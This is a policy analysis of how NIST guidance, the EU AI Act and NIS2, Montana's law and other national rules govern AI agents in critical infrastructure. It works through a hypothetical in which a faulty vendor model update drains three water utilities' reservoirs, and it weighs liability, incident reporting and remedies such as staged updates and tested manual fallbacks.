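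When NIST asked for comments on its draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, respondents disagreed about how to cover agents. Some wanted a separate section, some wanted agents covered throughout the framework, and others wanted them covered only in the parts where they matter most. In May 2026, NIST put all three options to participants and seems to have preferred the last, which would keep the existing structure.

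NIST's sample text for the second option describes agents that respond to a suspected intrusion with a high degree of autonomy, by locking accounts or cutting off access. Wrongly locking an account delays an office worker by an hour, but during a storm it could keep a control-room dispatcher from restoring power. A general framework that adds agents without considering equipment could therefore encourage a response that is dangerous in OT.

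Much of this dispute is about whether controls belong in an old framework or a new one, but a good control works equally well in either. The harder issue is what a cybersecurity framework should cover. NIST's overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, yet two agents can together drain a reservoir while all three are intact. Adding more explanations to the framework would not make it cover that failure.

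Extending existing frameworks therefore seems better for identities, access, logs and change control, where operators already have working procedures. Joint failures and conflicts between agents need new requirements, such as a test of the whole fleet or a cap on how many pumps may be off at once. These requirements could still go into existing frameworks, and would probably fit best with the safety and reliability rules that engineers already use for equipment, because those rules cover physical harm even when there is no attacker.

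### Uptake and measurable limits

Little public information exists about how many infrastructure operators follow any of this guidance. It is voluntary, and operators who adopt it do not have to tell anyone. BP and several Australian infrastructure organizations contributed to the OT principles, but this does not show that they apply the principles to their own agents. NIST received hundreds of responses, which suggests interest but does not show that operators have adopted the guidance.

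The inventories that New York now requires could provide some of the first evidence for one group of operators. They will be more useful if regulators also ask how many agents have an approved baseline, a named owner and a tested way to stop them. A utility that has adopted only 10 of the more than 100 practices in the Five Eyes guidance could truthfully report that it follows the guidance, but it would be harder for it to give a misleading answer about how many of its agents are missing from the registry.

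None of the documents sets a measurable threshold for a fleet, such as a maximum error rate, a deadline for detecting drift or a limit on how many agents may change at once. The OT principles come closest, in a fictional example about predicting generator failures. The system should give 30 days' warning, cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and use no more than 80 percent of network bandwidth. These figures concern one system and mostly measure its benefits, and the example requires only that false alarms be "rare."

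The functional safety standard IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on how often conventional safety equipment may fail. A protective device at the second of its four integrity levels must have a less than 1 in 100 chance of failing when it is needed. Showing that a language-model agent meets this limit would take roughly 300 tests, which a utility could run in a day. But the tests would be hard to make independent, and the result would no longer apply after the vendor changed the model.

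A single number for all fleets would also make little sense. Turning off ten pumps may be harmless in one city and leave another without water. A standard could instead require each operator to choose, justify and test its own limits and report the results. The water utility might commit to finding any changed setting within an hour, removing a permission from all fifty agents within a minute, and never letting agents turn off more than one pump per zone. Regulators could check those commitments without knowing how many pumps each zone can spare.

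## Binding law and the division of responsibility

The European Union's specific duties for AI in critical infrastructure will not apply until December 2027. Until then, European operators mainly have to follow the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that covers whatever software they use. The United States has no general federal law on AI agents in infrastructure. Its grid rules cover changes to certain computers, and its best-known state AI laws bind the companies that train the largest models.

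### When an agent is high-risk in the European Union

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are safety components used in managing and operating road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telephone networks, so an agent that manages a mobile network could count as high-risk. A separate safety law covers railway equipment.

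In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. A system that only improves efficiency, performance or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous.

| Agent at a water utility | High-risk? | Reason |
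|---|---|---|
| Books repair crews | Probably not | A late crew rarely endangers anyone |
| Watches pressure and warns of burst pipes | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Slows pumps to save energy | Depends on the site | A malfunction could leave a hospital or fire hydrants without water |
| Opens and closes reservoir drain valves | Probably | A malfunction could cause a flood or use up the firefighting reserve |

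The last two rows could lead to disputes because the AI Act's preamble describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A vendor could argue that an agent running the pumps is necessary, and is therefore a control system rather than a safety component. That argument seems weak, because the new definition covers any component whose failure is dangerous, and a preamble cannot override the articles. But courts have not had a chance to settle the question.

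Systems used for narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work are also exempt if they pose no significant risk. A provider that relies on one of these exemptions must document its reasons and register the system.

### What the vendor and the utility owe

Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses it. When a utility buys a finished agent, the vendor is the provider and the utility is the deployer.

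| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test the system and document it | Prepare to use it as the instructions require |
| Human control | Let people interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | Assign trained people who have the authority to step in |
| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| During use | Monitor performance and correct, withdraw or disable a faulty system | Monitor operation and suspend use if the system becomes dangerous |
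| Serious incident | Report to the national authority | Tell the provider immediately, then the authority |

Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside inspector. The combined text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires them to test against metrics and probability thresholds that they set in advance. The Act sets no numbers for a fleet, but it will at least require each provider to choose some.

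Providers must also evaluate foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The vendor of an agent that fills a reservoir might therefore have to consider what happens when another vendor's agent drains it. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or better information, so the utility would still have to test the two agents together.

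These duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on July 27, as Lewis Silkin reports in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for infrastructure systems is December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that will supervise and assess compliance were behind schedule.

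A system already on the market by December 2027 is generally exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was on the market in time. A utility could therefore install one pump agent in November 2027 and 49 identical ones later, and all 50 would be exempt. Replacing the underlying model might end the exemption, but the Act does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant.

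### When a utility becomes the provider

A utility takes on an agent vendor's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the vendor did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

| Change | Likely provider afterwards |
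|---|---|
| The utility adjusts an alarm limit within the range in the vendor's instructions | Vendor |
| The utility replaces the model in a high-risk agent with one the vendor never assessed | Utility, if the change affects compliance |
| The utility lets a crew-booking agent stop pumps | Utility, if a wrong stop could endanger people |
| The utility builds its own valve agent on a general-purpose model | Utility, from the start |
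| The vendor updates the model in its own agent | Vendor, which may have to repeat its assessment |

An engineer might make the third change in a few minutes in a permissions menu, so a utility could become a provider without its legal department knowing. Its change control should include a check on whether each new tool or permission would make the utility a provider.

When a utility becomes the provider, the original provider must help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the utility access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms could therefore leave the utility with all the duties of a provider and little of the information it needs to fulfill them.

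The utility must also have a written agreement with the supplier of any model or tool in its high-risk system, covering the information and access the utility needs. A supplier that doesn't want its model used in a pumping station can refuse to sign, so the utility is better off finding out whether the supplier will sign before building the agent.

### What NIS2 already requires

NIS2 generally applies to companies in sectors such as energy, transport, water and digital infrastructure that have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover, so it usually does not cover a one-person water authority. Member states had to implement it in national law by October 2024, but many were late.

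The company's cybersecurity measures must include access control, an inventory of assets, plans for continuing the service, and secure purchasing and maintenance. The management board has to approve and oversee these measures and take training, and its members can be liable if the company breaks the rules. A board that approves a fleet of agents therefore cannot leave the fleet's cybersecurity entirely to the IT department.

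Companies must consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier. If a utility buys its agents from a platform company that rents a model from a model developer, the developer is only an indirect supplier. The utility should ask the platform company to name the model and pass on notices about changes to it.

After a significant incident, NIS2 requires the company to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so a faulty update can count as one even without an attacker.

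### Montana's missing shutdown duty

The bill that the Montana Legislature first considered would have required an off switch for AI in infrastructure, though Montana is sometimes described as the American state that has this requirement. A company using AI to control a critical facility would have had to be able to disable that control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Each year, it would also have had to test and review a plan for running the facility without AI.

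Neither duty is in the enacted version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). The act requires only that the company develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline, and that the policy consider a recognized framework such as NIST's. The company does not have to test the policy or show it to anyone, and the act sets no penalty. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) still summarizes the law as requiring shutdowns, which may explain some of the confusion.

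Even the remaining duty may not cover many agents. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act never defines. The act excludes AI that performs narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. It also excludes technology that gives information or recommendations in natural language and is subject to an acceptable-use policy, so a language model that advises a dispatcher could be exempt.

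The main purpose of Montana's act is to limit government. Any state restriction on the private use of computing that infringes rights to property or free expression must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The first version of the bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical facilities as such an interest, but the final version lists only the risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still require an off switch later, but its lawyers would have to justify the requirement without that explicit support.

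### Why the frontier AI laws do not reach utilities

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, which both take effect at the start of 2027, also regulate large developers. These laws do not cover a utility that only rents a model, however dangerous its use of the model may be.

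These laws could still help utilities indirectly. A utility can read a developer's safety framework before signing a contract, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. But the laws focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so an audit could find no problem with a model that misreads a valve's status code.

Utility regulators have more direct power. New York's Public Service Commission ordered AI inventories in September 2026, and that order binds the companies that run the equipment. A commission with that authority could also ask for a shutdown test.

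### China and other countries

China requires operators of what it calls critical information infrastructure to have a dedicated security department, and the head of the organization carries overall responsibility. Since November 2025, operators have had to report serious network incidents within an hour, including those caused by software defects. A separate rule requires power companies to isolate their control networks from their management networks. China's rules on generative AI cover services for the public, so they would generally not apply to an agent that a power company uses only internally.

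South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies AI used in energy supply and drinking water as "high-impact". Its duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. A utility that only uses an agent internally may count only as a user, which would leave most of the duties with its vendor.

Australia has the strongest emergency powers among these examples. Under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, the government can direct an operator to take or refrain from an action during a serious incident. In 2024, parliament extended these powers beyond cyber incidents. The government can use them only when other rules offer no practical and effective response.

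### One update, three utilities

Suppose a vendor replaces the model behind its agents at midnight. The new model misreads a status code from one make of drain valve as meaning that the valve is stuck, and opens it as a test. Three water utilities use that valve. Each has a reservoir with 6,000 cubic meters of water, including 2,000 for firefighting, and each open valve drains 1,000 cubic meters an hour.

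Utility A notices after 30 minutes and closes its valve. Utility B needs two hours. Utility C has no night shift, so it falls below its firefighting reserve at 4 a.m. and runs out of water at 6 a.m.

#### Who could have prevented it?

The vendor had the best chance to prevent this because it alone knew that all three utilities would receive the update at the same time. It could have tested the model with that valve, or updated utility A first and waited until morning before updating the others.

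Each utility could also have protected itself by insisting on a fixed model version, requiring a person's approval before an agent drains a reservoir, or installing a float switch that closes the valve at a set level. The switch would have worked even if the other measures had failed. The valve's manufacturer may share the blame if its manual described the status code badly.

None of the utilities could have known that the others were exposed. Even if utility C had run its own agents flawlessly for years, it would have had no way to find out at 12:30 that utility A had just closed the same type of valve.

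#### Who must report it?

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Would this case count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Each utility | 24 hours for the early warning | Yes, if the disruption is severe |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider | Two days for critical infrastructure, usually 15 for other harm | Uncertain |
| California's SB 53 | The model's developer | 15 days | Probably not |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Nobody | None | No |
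| China's incident rules | The infrastructure operator | One hour | Yes, if the damage is serious enough |

It is uncertain whether the AI Act would require the provider to report the incident, because a disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported only if it is "serious and irreversible". Utility C can refill its reservoir within a day or two, so the disruption may not count. But if the water flooded nearby houses, the provider would have to report serious harm to property.

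Reporting also depends on who built the agents. If the vendor sold them as finished products, one provider reports three failures and can see the pattern. If each utility built its own agent on the vendor's model, three providers each report one failure, perhaps to three different authorities.

All of these deadlines are too slow to help utility C, which needed a warning within four hours. Even a report filed within one hour helps only if the authority passes it on at night to someone who can close a valve.

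#### Who can stop it everywhere?

Each utility can stop its own agents. The vendor can probably stop all of them by switching off the model, but that would leave the valves open. It could also restore the old model, which might close them, but that would be another untested change. The safest course would be for the vendor to call all three utilities, while each closes its valve through conventional controls.

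In the European Union, no single authority supervises all three agents if the utilities are in different countries. The Commission's AI Office will be solely responsible for many systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but the Omnibus leaves infrastructure systems to national authorities. Those authorities can order a recall, which under the Act can mean disabling a system at the customer's site. The normal procedure can give companies up to 15 working days to correct a problem, but authorities can act faster when the risk is serious. NIS2 authorities can also give binding instructions to the utilities in their country.

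The Commission can restrict a general-purpose model across the Union. Doing so because of a fault with one make of valve would reach all three utilities, but it would also affect hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses the model.

In the United States, no one seems to have clear authority to stop all three. The energy secretary can issue orders during a grid security emergency, but the law limits such emergencies to attacks and geomagnetic storms and does not cover water. Regan (2026) notes in *Powering the Future* that President Trump has declared the security of the bulk-power system a national emergency, but that system includes only the high-voltage grid. Australia's minister could probably act if the utilities were large enough, but is unlikely to be able to do so within four hours.

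A new emergency power should therefore let authorities order operators to return a certain type of equipment to conventional control, using a fallback they have already tested. This would be safer than ordering them to halt agents.

### Who pays

Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. Suppose three utilities each pay a vendor $60,000 a year and each lose $2 million. Under such a limit, the vendor owes them at most $180,000 of their combined $6 million in losses.

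This weakens the vendor's reason to prevent such failures. If the chance of a failure is 10 percent a year, the expected loss is $600,000 a year, of which the vendor bears $18,000. Tests that cost $100,000 a year and halve the risk would reduce the expected loss by $300,000, but would save the vendor only $9,000. The vendor's reputation gives it another reason to test, but a small utility can't easily measure how careful a vendor is.

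Under unlimited liability, many vendors would raise their prices or stop selling to utilities. A middle course is to set a higher cap for losses from changes that the customer did not approve, because the vendor can avoid this risk by asking first.

New EU rules on product liability apply to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. They cover software, including AI, and a manufacturer remains responsible for defects introduced by its own updates. A resident whose home flooded because of a defect could claim compensation without proving that the vendor was careless. The utility could not claim for its own losses under these rules, which protect only individuals and exclude property used solely for professional purposes.

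The utility therefore depends on its contract with the vendor. The contract should cover model versions, notice periods, logs and emergency contacts, and should state whether the vendor must warn the utility about failures at other customers' sites.

A one-person water authority has little power to negotiate any of this. Several small authorities could buy together, or a state could publish standard terms and require vendors to accept them in sales to water systems.

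### Proposals for closing the gap

Pendleton and colleagues want the United States to act now, while it can still fix problems at a reasonable cost. They expect AI to gradually replace staff, leaving fewer people to step in when something goes wrong, as had already happened at night at Utility C.

Acting early also carries a risk, because lawmakers may require the wrong controls. The EU set its 2026 deadline before the technical standards existed and then had to postpone it. Governments can reduce this risk by starting with measures that will be useful whatever future models look like, such as tested fallbacks and fast warnings. *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (Sledjeski) similarly builds on existing practices to set priorities, in case Congress decides to regulate.

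The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, makes 18 recommendations and argues that operational resilience should be a central goal of American AI security policy. It is mainly about attackers who use AI. Better defenses against them would not have helped the three utilities, because their agents were following a legitimate vendor's model.

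#### Warnings that arrive in time

Shared incident reporting could have saved utility C if utility A's discovery had reached it by 1 a.m., when utility C's reservoir still held 5,000 cubic meters. Warning utilities that quickly requires a short alert to everyone with the same equipment, and a full report later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under NIS2 and several other laws, which would reduce paperwork but would not by itself speed up warnings.

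Companies have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report can show attackers where a utility is weak, and lawyers may worry that it will be used in court. But the first alert needs to include only the model version, the type of valve and the wrong action. Confidentiality can also encourage people to report, as it has in aviation, where NASA has collected reports from pilots and others since 1976, removed identifying details and shared the lessons. A similar service for agents would have to work much faster. Some of its alerts would be wrong, and a utility that received a false alarm might have to operate manually for an hour.

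#### Updating one customer first

Regulators could require vendors to stage updates across their infrastructure customers as well as within each fleet. In the example, the vendor would have spared the other two utilities if it had waited until morning after updating utility A.

The main objection is that this would delay security fixes. For an urgent fix, a vendor could shorten the stages, as an operator can within its own fleet, by sending the fix to a few customers first and to the rest a few hours later. The first customers would need staff on duty, and the vendor should rotate which customers go first so that the same utilities do not always take the risk.

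#### Stress tests

Banking regulators test many banks against the same hypothetical crisis and compare the results. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of AI infrastructure so that one component's failure does not bring down whole systems. A water regulator could ask every utility what would happen if its main AI vendor went offline for three days, or if all its agents opened the same type of valve.

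The test should include both agent failures that disrupt infrastructure and infrastructure failures that disable agents. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs the power, water and telecommunications it helps to manage. If a blackout shuts down the data center that hosts a power company's agents, the company loses them just when it has to restore the grid.

Cost is a serious objection. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If each test costs $10,000, testing all of them would cost $500 million. But fewer than a tenth of the systems serve about four-fifths of the customers, so testing the largest 5,000 would cover most people for $50 million. Attackers would want the results, so regulators should publish only totals, such as how many utilities could last three days.

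#### Dependence on one vendor

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warns that a weakness in one model can spread because only a few companies build the models that other sectors depend on. It wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with a lead agency and common security standards. Choosing that agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already play large roles in AI policy, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Designation would mainly improve coordination. ARI also wants Congress to let the government set security baselines, which would change vendors' obligations more than designation would.

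A stricter approach would limit how many utilities may use the same model. If 60 of a country's 100 utilities used one model and the limit were 30, 30 utilities would have to switch. Some would end up with a less accurate model, which could cause more failures than the limit prevents. Limiting how many utilities may use the same vendor would miss cases where two vendors resell the same model, so regulators would first need to know which model each agent uses.

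European financial regulation offers a milder alternative. Banks must assess how much they depend on technology suppliers and plan how to leave them. In November 2025, regulators designated 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector, which lets them inspect those companies directly. A similar list for infrastructure could include the vendors whose failure would affect the most people.

For a single utility, the most useful requirement may be the one that Montana removed, which was to have a plan for running the facility without AI and to test that plan every year. Such a plan works whichever vendor fails and whatever the cause, and it doesn't slow down security fixes. It costs money because the utility has to keep enough trained people and conventional equipment. At utility C, a float switch and a paid on-call engineer would probably have been enough.
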